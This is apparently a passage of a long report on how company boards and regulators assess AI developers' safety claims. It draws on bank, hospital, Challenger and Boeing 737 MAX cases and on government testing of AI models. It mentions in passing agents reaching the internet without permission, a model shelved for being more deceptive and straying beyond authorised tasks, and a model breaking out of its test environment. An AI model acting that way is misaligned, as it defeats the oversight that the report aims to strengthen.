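| Two more weeks of elicitation will not raise the hacking score above 50% | 90% | Approved | Another team tried, with better tools | False, it reached 56% |
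| The filter blocks at least 99% of a listed set of attacks | 95% | Approved | Outside testers repeated the test | True |
| No agent used inside the company has reached the internet without permission | 80% | Approved | Staff searched all the logs | False, three had |
| The new model cannot finish the longest hacking task | 70% | Rejected | Testing continued after the vote | True |

After 40 such claims, the board could calculate its own error rates. If 30 turned out true and it had approved 27 of them, its under-reliance rate would be 10%. If it had also approved six of the ten false ones, its over-reliance rate would be 60%, which would give the directors a good reason to change how they decide. They could also compare the engineer's stated confidence with the results.

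It would be easy to keep a record that makes engineers look more reliable than they are. To prevent this, someone has to write down the exact claim, the version of the model and the tools before anyone knows the result, and a person who didn't make the claim should judge whether it was true. The company should recheck a random sample of claims, because checking only those that ended in incidents would miss most of the errors. If 30 randomly chosen claims all pass a thorough check, the share of false ones is probably below about 10%. The company also has to keep testing some of the models that the board rejected. The record should show how hard each claim was to get right, because an engineer could otherwise earn a good reputation by making easy predictions.

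One company may take years to collect 40 useful claims, and by then its staff and models will have changed. An auditor or a regulator could pool the records of several developers and tell every board how often a "below threshold" result still holds after another month of elicitation. That figure would give a director a starting point, though it would not show whether this engineer is reliable. For the committee in the example, it might be more useful than any explanation of the 47%.

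Even this record lets the board test only the smaller claims behind a prediction that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe, such as how thorough the elicitation was and whether the monitoring works. If a quarter of those claims turn out to be false, the board has little reason to believe the prediction.

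## Whether technical expertise among executives and directors improves decisions about risk

A record of past claims takes years to build, so a board that wants better judgement sooner can try to recruit someone who already has it. If one of the four directors had spent ten years testing AI models, she would already understand elicitation. But she might not vote more cautiously, because people who understand a risk well are sometimes more willing to take it.

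### What directors say about their own boards

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers about 600 directors of American public companies. Of the 299 who gave reasons for wanting to replace a colleague, 39% cited insufficient expertise, up from 21% a year earlier. That is about 117 people, or a fifth of everyone surveyed. PwC calls expertise the "primary reason", although directors could choose as many reasons as they liked. The 18-point rise is probably not chance, since the margin of error is about seven points, but the directors may have been thinking of any kind of expertise, not just AI.

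When choosing a new board member, 81% of directors rate cultural fit as very important, and only 27% say the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. Yet 71% name AI among the skills their board most needs to strengthen. PwC sees a mismatch between these answers, but it may be smaller than it looks, because a board can want all its members to learn about AI without wanting to give one of its few seats to a specialist. PwC also sells advice to boards, so it benefits when directors think they lack skills.

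Directors elsewhere are not much more confident. In a survey of 444 directors by the business school INSEAD, 36% felt prepared to tap AI's potential, BusinessWorld reports. That question was about opportunities, and a director could feel ready to profit from AI without knowing how to read a hacking evaluation.

### Counting the experts

Other researchers have looked at directors' backgrounds instead of asking how they feel. *Corporate AI Governance* (2026), by IVADO, a research and training consortium led by the Université de Montréal, covers the TSX 60, an index of 60 large Canadian companies. In 2026, 93% of these companies named AI as a significant risk, and 87% reported that their board oversees it, up from 58% a year before. Kervin's *AI oversight is growing faster than board expertise in Canada* (2026) reports that only 6% of their directors met the researchers' criteria for AI literacy.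 That figure depends heavily on the criteria, and IVADO's first recommendation is to define what AI literacy means for a board.

The share of directors who know enough about AI can also be much lower than the share of boards with at least one such director. If 6% of directors knew enough and were spread randomly across boards of ten, about 46% of boards would have at least one of them (1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46). In a separate study, the law firm Fasken (2026) found that 20% of the Canadian companies it surveyed had directors with specific AI knowledge, while only 4% had an executive whose title or description mentioned AI.

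The largest count of AI experts on boards comes from the MSCI Institute, part of a company that sells stock indexes and ratings. *Enhancing AI Governance*, by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, covers 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed markets. The share with an AI expert on the board rose from 15% in December 2021 to 25% in June 2025, although only 286 of the 14,528 directors (2%) qualified as experts.

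They then checked whether each expert was in a position to use what she knew. She had to be independent of management, have a financial stake in the company or expect to acquire one, sit on fewer than four boards, and hold a committee seat or another role with some influence. Only 14% of boards had an expert who met all these conditions. Experts most often fell short because they lacked an influential role, which suggests that some boards recruited an expert and then left her off the committees that do the board's work.

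Tufford and colleagues identified the experts from biographies published by companies, which may overstate their expertise. Nearly half of the Fortune 100 mentioned AI when describing their directors' qualifications in 2025, up from 26% the year before, according to figures from the accounting firm EY reported by Corporate Compliance Insights. The experience behind those descriptions varied widely, so part of the apparent growth in AI expertise may only reflect companies mentioning it more often.

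Even a real expert can make a board worse at its job. Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise boards, warn in *Board Oversight of AI* that the other directors may defer to her too readily and lose their reason to learn about AI themselves. She may also own shares in AI companies or have ties to their suppliers. The lawyers think every director should have basic AI literacy but that very few companies need an AI expert on the board. An AI developer is presumably one of those few. If the former tester on the committee says that 47% is fine and three colleagues agree because they defer to her, all four votes rest on one person's judgment.

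These studies all count experts, but none compares the decisions of boards with and without them. Research on digital knowledge comes a little closer to that comparison. Peter Weill and colleagues found in *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (2019) that large American companies with at least three digitally experienced directors grew faster and earned higher returns than other companies. But growth is a poor measure of how well a board handles risk, and fast-growing companies can attract such directors more easily.

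### Financial experts before and during the crisis of 2008

Researchers have studied financial expertise for decades and know far more about it than about technical expertise. Some of this work looks at errors in company accounts, which a board's audit committee is supposed to prevent. In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, Agrawal and Chadha (2005) found that companies with more financial expertise on the board were less likely to restate their accounts (correct figures they had already published). Accountants are well placed to catch such errors, and few board members want them to be missed.

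Bank directors can understand a risk perfectly and still disagree about whether to take it. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. This is close to the reverse of the common complaint after the crisis that bank boards knew too little about finance.

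| Study | Banks | Measure of expertise | What went with more expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues (2010 draft) | 193 to 322 American institutions a year, 2003 to 2008 | Share of independent directors with a background in finance | A further 5% fall in share prices in 2007 and 2008, when the average fall was 40% |
| Fernandes and Fich | 398 American banks | Average years that outside directors had spent in the financial sector | Returns about 4 points higher in 2007 and 2008, and a 1.5-point lower chance of failure |
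| Froneberg and colleagues | 200 German cooperative banks, 2004 to 2009 | Financial expertise of the supervisory board | More risk, and no better performance |

In the two American studies, "more" means one standard deviation more, roughly the gap between an average bank and one clearly above average. The first row comes from Minton, Taillard and Williamson's *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), an early version of their study. The third comes from *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (2015) by Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, who suspect that overconfident entrepreneurs on the boards were to blame.

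Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, studied the same crisis with the same database of directors but reached the opposite conclusion. Minton and colleagues attribute this to differences in the banks studied, the other factors each team controlled for, and the definition of expertise. Their definition includes hedge fund managers, finance directors of ordinary companies and professors of economics. Fernandes and Fich counted years spent working for financial firms or sitting on their boards, so a director who had worked at a bank through several recessions would score highly. The two teams may have measured different qualities, with long banking experience making people more careful and general financial skill making them more willing to take risks.

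The result on failures also rests on very few banks. In the less experienced half of the sample, 4.7% of banks failed (about nine), compared with 1% (about two) in the more experienced half. If three or four banks had fared differently, the result would have changed.

These studies can't show what would happen if a board appointed an expert, because banks choose their own directors. A bank that is willing to take more risk may recruit people who understand complicated investments, and that willingness would then explain both the experts and the losses. When Minton and colleagues controlled for how much each bank had lent against property, along with several other features, the link between expertise and share prices disappeared in the full sample and remained only among the larger banks. They also looked for signs that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve their plans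 without challenge, and found none. But they concede that they can't rule out that banks willing to take more risk would have done even worse without their experts.

If the experts did have an effect, their motives may explain it better than any lack of skill. Among the large banks, those with more experts held less capital to absorb losses. Minton and colleagues point out in their 2011 summary of the research that independent directors owe their duty to shareholders, who keep the profits when a gamble pays off and can lose only what they have invested when it doesn't. Depositors and taxpayers bear some of the remaining losses. A director who understands this and serves her shareholders well may favour more risk.

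The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Suppose a release would earn the shareholders $500 million but carries a 1% chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The shareholders can lose at most the $20 billion their company is worth, so their expected loss is $200 million and their expected net gain is $300 million. If all the damage is counted, the release has an expected net loss of $500 million. A director who knows little about AI and puts the chance of an attack at 5% would vote no, even if she cared only about shareholders. An expert who corrects her figure to 1% might persuade her to vote yes, which would leave the public worse off on average.

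This is a reason to be wary of one of the conditions in *Enhancing AI Governance*. Tufford and colleagues count it in a director's favour if she owns at least $150,000 of the company's shares or is subject to a policy on owning them, because that ties her interests to the company's long-term success. This makes sense for most of a board's work, but when a danger falls mainly on people outside the company, owning shares gives her a reason to put the company's interests ahead of theirs.

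### Doctors who run hospitals

Hospitals are a useful comparison with banks because researchers can count deaths as well as profits. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* reviewed research on hospitals led by doctors and other clinicians, and all but one of the studies of quality it covered linked clinical leaders with better care. *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* found mostly better results under medical leaders, though some studies showed no difference. In one study it reviewed, hospitals with medical leaders did better on deaths and patient satisfaction but worse financially.

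Doctors may bring loyalty to patients as well as knowledge of medicine, much as the bank experts brought loyalty to shareholders. Or good hospitals may prefer to appoint doctors. *Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* found that patients were more likely to recommend hospitals with a doctor as chief executive, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other differences between the hospitals.

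A hospital board's practices may matter as much as its membership. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* describes a 2009 survey of 490 American hospitals by Jiang and colleagues, who compared boards' practices with a score for deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Hospitals whose boards had a quality committee scored 6.2, against 7.9 for the others. Those whose boards regularly discussed quality at meetings scored 6.5, against 8.6. Board members can put quality on the agenda without knowing any medicine. Other practices made no measurable difference, including board involvement in vetting doctors, which seems to require the most medical knowledge. These results are also correlations, and well-run hospitals probably have well-run boards.

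### One in 100,000

Case studies can show how knowledge gets lost within a single decision better than correlations across hundreds of boards can. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, which killed all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated it, wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the lower ones.

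Feynman pointed out that if the odds of losing a shuttle on a flight were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years (109,500 flights) and expect to lose only one. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. By the method used earlier for the 300 clean tests, 24 flights without a loss rule out only a failure rate above about 12%. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure that way.

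Even an outstanding design probably could not have justified the managers' confidence. Feynman cited 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on Challenger. He thought a fair failure rate for mature designs might be 1 in 50, and that even 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable with the technology of the time. The managers were in effect claiming that the whole shuttle was 2,000 times safer than a mature rocket of this type.

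The accident was strong evidence against the managers' estimate. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights was about 22% by the engineers' estimate and about 0.025% by the managers'. If someone had been 99% sure of the managers' figure and saw the engineers' as the only alternative, their confidence should have dropped to about 10% after the accident. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

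A director who knew no rocketry could have questioned the managers' figure with a calculator. The case offers less support for the value of expertise, because many of the people who made the bad decisions had it. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because the rubber seals in the boosters might not work in the cold. NASA officials objected. A senior Thiokol executive then told Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his mind, although he had learned nothing new about the seals, and Thiokol approved the launch. By then, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas the usual rule required proof that it was safe.

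Experts with a stake in the answer can also be optimistic. Feynman found that the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of a shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300 and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. A board that heard only from the manufacturer's engineers would have been badly misled, even though those engineers were experts.

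Feynman also described a mistake that a director could learn to recognise. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a seal. Officials were reassured by a "safety factor of three", because the seal would have survived three times the damage. But the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all. If a lorry crosses a new bridge and a beam cracks a third of the way through, nobody should conclude that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be. Similarly, when an engineer reports that a filter stopped an AI agent from reaching the internet without permission, a director can ask whether anyone had expected the agent to try.

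### What reached Boeing's board

At Thiokol, the warning reached a senior executive, who overruled it under pressure. Shareholders who later sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated, alleged that the board had no regular way of hearing about safety. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings set off software that pushed the nose down. The aviation regulator had approved the aircraft, relying partly on Boeing's own work.

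The Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case about a health-care company, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's most serious risks. Once they have that system, they may not knowingly ignore its warnings. A director who makes an honest mistake, even a stupid one, has not breached the duty, and shareholders who sue under it usually lose. But in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's whole business was making food, but its board had no system for hearing about food safety.

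In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let the central claim against Boeing's directors go ahead too. At that stage she had to accept the shareholders' account, in which no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and no rule required managers to report safety problems to the board. The shareholders also alleged that, after the first crash, the directors accepted the managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so no court decided whether they had breached their duty.

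Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, was an aerospace engineer and sat on the board. He presumably understood aircraft better than most of his fellow directors, who had little information besides his account. As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. That may well have been useful, but technical expertise doesn't help a director assess reports she never receives.

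The law requires less understanding than Bloomfield asks for. Gesser and colleagues explain that under section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on officers or experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care, on matters within those people's competence. This gives them a defence if shareholders accuse them of carelessness. The hospital finance director could therefore rely on the engineer to understand how the hacking tests work without breaking the law. However, the Caremark duty requires her to make sure that somebody tells the board about such things. Both rules exist mainly to protect shareholders, and a board could satisfy them while imposing a large risk on everybody else.

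### What boards at AI developers can stop

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes the usual case for involving boards at AI developers, which is that senior managers may concentrate on short-term results and only the board can overrule them from inside the company. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published frameworks of 12 developers and found that most boards had little formal part in safety decisions, while chief executives usually had a great deal of freedom to decide whether to go ahead.

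Nine of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on board oversight of risk. OpenAI scored 90%. Under its framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can overturn managers' decisions or order a different action. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%, because its board or risk committee makes the final decision. Anthropic's board approves the company's safety policy and receives reports on models' abilities and safeguards, but it scored only 25% because it had no committee assigned to risk. Anthropic was also the only developer with a clear oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

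The six companies that signed the White House Accord have since promised independent board committees, so these scores may be out of date. The scores also measure only formal powers, and a committee with the right to stop a release may never be told of a reason to use it.

OpenAI's safety committee had four members when it became independent of management in September 2024. The chairman, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning who has studied how to trick AI models into misbehaving. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter could probably have understood the engineer's full report without help, and Nakasone had spent years dealing with cyberattacks. Few boards in any industry have as much relevant knowledge. That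 knowledge did not prevent the breach of July 2026, though the committee may never have heard about the employees' warnings.

Of the five directors on Anthropic's board in mid-2025, Dario Amodei knew the most about AI, but he was also the chief executive, whose claims the board had to judge. He would not qualify as independent under the test in *Enhancing AI Governance*. Because the field is young, many of the best-qualified people already work for a developer, so a board may have to choose between a director who understands the safety tests and one who has no stake in the results.

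Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 show that AI companies sometimes shelve or delay models for safety reasons. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

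Executives explained both decisions, but their boards may have ordered the delays, approved them, or only heard about them, so neither case is evidence about directors. OpenAI's conduct is some evidence about executives. Before July, its leaders had answered employees' warnings by pointing to the release schedule, and by September the company was giving up a release date because of bad test results. Its executives can't have learned much about machine learning in those few months. It seems more likely that the breach had changed what they were willing to risk, or that this time the warning came as a failed test against a written standard, which is harder to dismiss than an email.

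### Separating knowledge from motive

There are only a dozen or so AI developers, and they differ in almost every way, so statistics on them won't show whether experts improve decisions about risk. Researchers could learn more from companies in general by studying directors who leave because they reach a compulsory retirement age, since the timing of these departures doesn't depend on how much risk the company is willing to take. If boards that lose a cybersecurity specialist this way suffer more breaches over the next few years than boards that lose a lawyer of the same age, the specialist was probably helping to prevent them. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a board can see a retirement coming and find another specialist in time.

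An experiment could separate the effect of experts' knowledge from the effect of their incentives. Researchers would set up mock committees of four experienced directors, replace one member of some committees with an AI evaluation specialist, and give every committee the same mix of sound and flawed safety claims. Half of the committees would receive a bonus for each profitable release, with no deduction for harm to outsiders, and the rest would receive a fixed fee.

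If the specialists helped under both kinds of pay, boards should recruit them. If they helped only under the fixed fee, the result would resemble the pattern at the large banks, and a developer would have to change how it pays its directors before it could expect much from an expert. If the other directors voted as the specialist did, whether she was right or wrong, the company could hire her as an adviser instead of a director and ask the directors to write down their own views before she speaks.

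## How regulators handle technical assurances they cannot check

Unlike a board, which can add one specialist, a regulator can hire dozens, demand documents by law and often keep a product off the market until it is satisfied. But regulators still depend heavily on the companies they supervise, because those companies employ most of the people who understand the product. Aviation and banking regulators have relied on companies in this way for years, and investigators have closely examined what went wrong in both fields.

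### The software that the regulator did not understand

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. The agency can't check every part itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of the design meet the rules. Most aviation authorities delegate work this way.

After the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join it in reviewing how it had certified the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation to which the FAA had delegated certification powers. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, which left two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. The FAA initially let Boeing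 approve about 40% of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as the work went on. It at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on the flight-control software involved in the crashes, but later delegated those too.

That software, known as MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. In the reviewers' words, it went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing didn't update its safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case and assumed that pilots would correct any mistaken activation. The software also relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final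 Committee Report*.

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) describes a government finding that FAA staff involved in the flight tests had heard of the change, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. Boeing's description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for an older 737. Its hazard analysis reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and only as a summary that left out important assumptions kept in Boeing's internal records. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of the software either.

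The certifying engineers were in much the same position as the four directors with their two-page summary, except that they had the legal power to ask for more. They could use that power only if they knew something was missing. Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker, so nobody drew the FAA's attention to it.

A well-informed reader might have caught a problem in one of Boeing's calculations. A hazardous MCAS failure had to have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by 1 in 1,000 to account for how rarely the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flying range, so the failure itself could be as likely as 1 in 10,000 and still pass. According to the reviewers, the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing test flights, and using it this way was not standard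 practice. A director could check the multiplication, but only a specialist would know that Boeing shouldn't have used that figure.

### What the investigators blamed

The reviewers thought a staff shortage may have kept too many FAA specialists out of the project, and found that some of the engineers who did take part had little experience with its key technical aspects. They believed FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Democratic staff on the House committee used harsher language in their report, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry.

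All these investigators knew which software to examine, but an FAA engineer in 2016 had thousands of pages on every system in the aircraft, so it is hard to say how likely a better-staffed office would have been to pick out MCAS. The same certification system had also helped produce an excellent safety record, with one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

More knowledge would not have solved every problem, because Boeing's own delegates, who presumably understood the design best, had the least freedom to object to it. The reviewers found signs that these employees were under undue pressure. The employees also had to try to resolve problems within Boeing before raising them with the FAA's experts.

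Running its own tests does not always help a regulator. Before letting the 737 MAX fly again, the FAA used simulator tests to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. According to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation, Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests. A government laboratory that needs a developer's help to set up its tests could face the same problem.

### Banks that estimated their own risks

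Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the older rules, an ordinary company loan needed the same share of capital however likely the borrower was to default. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. A model estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and the lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs. Banks gain from low estimates because they can lend more with the same capital.

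Supervisors examined each of these models before approving it, and the bank had to have used it for at least three years. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates with what happened to the loans. It uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012, and focuses on the 45 banks that had adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so each bank had some loans for which its estimates determined the capital it had to hold and others still awaiting approval. Banks also made estimates for the loans awaiting approval, but gained nothing by making those estimates low.

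| | Estimate determined the capital | Estimate had no effect on the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For loans where low estimates reduced the capital they had to hold, the banks predicted fewer defaults, but more occurred. The banks also charged these borrowers higher interest, which suggests they knew the loans were risky, although interest rates were available for only part of the sample. A recession alone would not explain the overly optimistic forecasts, because the gap lasted through the recovery and the same banks' estimates for the waiting loans had no such bias.

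The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The bank whose capital depended on the answer typically gave an estimate 22% to 29% lower, for example 0.71% to 0.78% when the other bank gave 1%. Banks that were shorter of capital also gave lower estimates. If capital requirements had been based on actual default rates instead of estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, or about €80 billion instead of €46 billion.

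When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate for it did not change significantly, so this doesn't seem to have been crude cheating. The bias was larger in new loans. Relative to the banks' estimates, loans made in the year after the reform turned out 0.8 to 1 percentage points worse than loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They also consider less deliberate explanations, such as banks putting forward their most optimistic models first, but the capital would have been too low in either case.

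A developer has a similar incentive if a score of 50% on a hacking test would require it to add expensive safeguards. The result could come out at 47% without anyone falsifying it, just because the engineers stopped looking for better tools a little sooner than they would have if nothing depended on the score.

The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers were more likely to default. A supervisor who checked mainly for that would have correctly seen an improvement but missed that the estimates of default risk were too low overall. Similarly, an AI evaluation could rank ten AI models correctly by hacking ability but underestimate the ability of all ten.

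Behn and colleagues found the bias by comparing predictions with outcomes for tens of thousands of loans, without needing to understand how any model worked internally. An AI regulator could check modest claims this way, such as how often a filter fails, but not claims about catastrophes.

Experts who inspect such models on site can also correct them. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to its project report. The ECB (2021) announced that these produced more than 5,000 findings and binding orders to fix the problems. The investigations raised risk-weighted assets, the figure from which supervisors calculate required capital, by 12%, or about €275 billion, for the models investigated. The ECB was describing its own success, and the problems had built up under earlier supervision. But the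 investigators, who had knowledge, full access and the power to order changes, did change the banks' figures.

### When the supervisors quit

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) comes closer than either of these cases to comparing a regulator that has its experts with one that has lost them. It studies an episode from 1983, when the office that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that mostly finance homes) in Texas and four other southern states had to move from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervision staff quit instead, and only two supervisory agents moved.

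Although the rules stayed the same, the lenders' risky property investments grew by as much as 5 percentage points of their assets, compared with lenders in other districts. More of them failed, and the failures cost the public insurance fund more. According to a presentation by Kandrac and Schlusche of their work, the national board brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks in 1986, and the extra risk-taking then stopped. Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern, so the local economy probably does not explain the change.

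This is better evidence than the bank-board studies, because the staff left for reasons that had nothing to do with the lenders. It shows that supervisors matter, but it can't fully separate the effect of their skill from that of their presence, since a lender may behave better just because it expects a visit. The system had examiners, who mostly checked accounts against the rules, and supervisors, who could assess the quality of the loans and the managers. The supervisors' division was the one that lost its staff, which suggests that judgement played a part.

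### How governments get evidence about AI models

Governments obtain evidence about AI models by testing them, reading what developers submit, or both. The UK AI Security Institute mainly tests models, sometimes with safety filters off, by agreement with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also tests models under voluntary agreements. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the government assess their models before release.

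The EU AI Office has more legal power and relies more on documents. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documentation, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documentation is not enough. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models.

However, legal power does not guarantee access. In spring 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of unknown software flaws. According to people quoted by PPC Land, Anthropic replied that it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with other governments. The Commission confirmed an agreement on June 1, but the terms were not fully clear. It had already gained access to OpenAI's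 GPT-5.5-Cyber in May.

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that government testers at CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that it had fixed them within one business day. This is useful evidence that outside testers can find problems a company's own staff missed. But such a quick fix is a weak test of a voluntary arrangement. A stronger test would be a problem that the company could fix only by delaying a release for three months.

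### The voluntary review of June 2026

The order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, after rejecting a longer review, covers models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold.
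2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are above it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen their defences.

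The order also rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. If the NSA's testers conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, the order gives them no power to block it. They can tell the developer, whose executives and directors then have to decide whether to release it. The NSA's result could still be valuable to the four directors, if they were allowed to see it. It would be close to an independent second opinion, because different people would have tested the model on different tasks from the ones the company's engineer used.

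Keeping tests secret stops developers from training their models to pass them, but it also prevents outside specialists from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Expert officials also may not be neutral. In *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, thought that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

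Time is also short. The FAA had almost five years between Boeing's application and its approval of the 737 MAX, and still missed the problem with MCAS. Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tasks, but it leaves little time for elicitation or for investigating unexpected results.

The government may also lack qualified staff. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by PPC Land, suggests that the order gave the Treasury a leading role because it is one of the few departments whose cybersecurity staff survived recent cuts. His colleague Vinh Nguyen warns that defining covered models too broadly would overwhelm the few people able to test them, while defining them too narrowly would let dangerous models through. He also wants the review to cover the whole system around a model, since a model that looks unremarkable alone may become dangerous when connected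 to other software. MCAS went wrong in a similar way, because nobody assessed it together with everything else that would be happening in the cockpit.

A voluntary review may also miss the companies that most need it. Craig McDonogh, who runs an advisory firm, expects developers that already test carefully to take part and receive the government's endorsement, while careless ones stay away and face no consequences. The bank study offers some support for this, since the banks with the most to gain from low estimates produced the lowest ones.

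### Whether officials use what experts tell them

An agency's findings change a decision only if somebody with authority notices them. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested part of this in a field experiment with American state legislators, published in 2023 as *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Working with an AI policy organisation, they emailed legislators about AI and randomly varied whether the message relied on a story or on expert information. Legislators engaged with the stories, for instance by clicking on a link, about as much as they did with the expert information.

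Clicks measure interest rather than judgement, so the experiment doesn't show whether a story would also have changed a vote. State legislators are also generalists with small staffs, and an NSA official would presumably read a technical report more closely. Still, the result gives agencies a reason not to assume that good evidence will attract attention by itself. A legislator may be more likely to read failure rates if they come with an account of how one model broke out of its test environment.

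### How to find out whether government expertise helps

A government could measure the value of its specialists by randomly choosing which safety claims they test. Suppose an agency has 120 claims to assess over several years. Officials decide a random half from the developer's documents alone, while the agency's own staff also test the model for the rest. An outside team with full access later checks all 120. If officials missed a serious flaw in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, about 60 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few agencies see 120 new models, but each model comes with several claims. The agency should always test claims about the most serious dangers and randomize only the rest.

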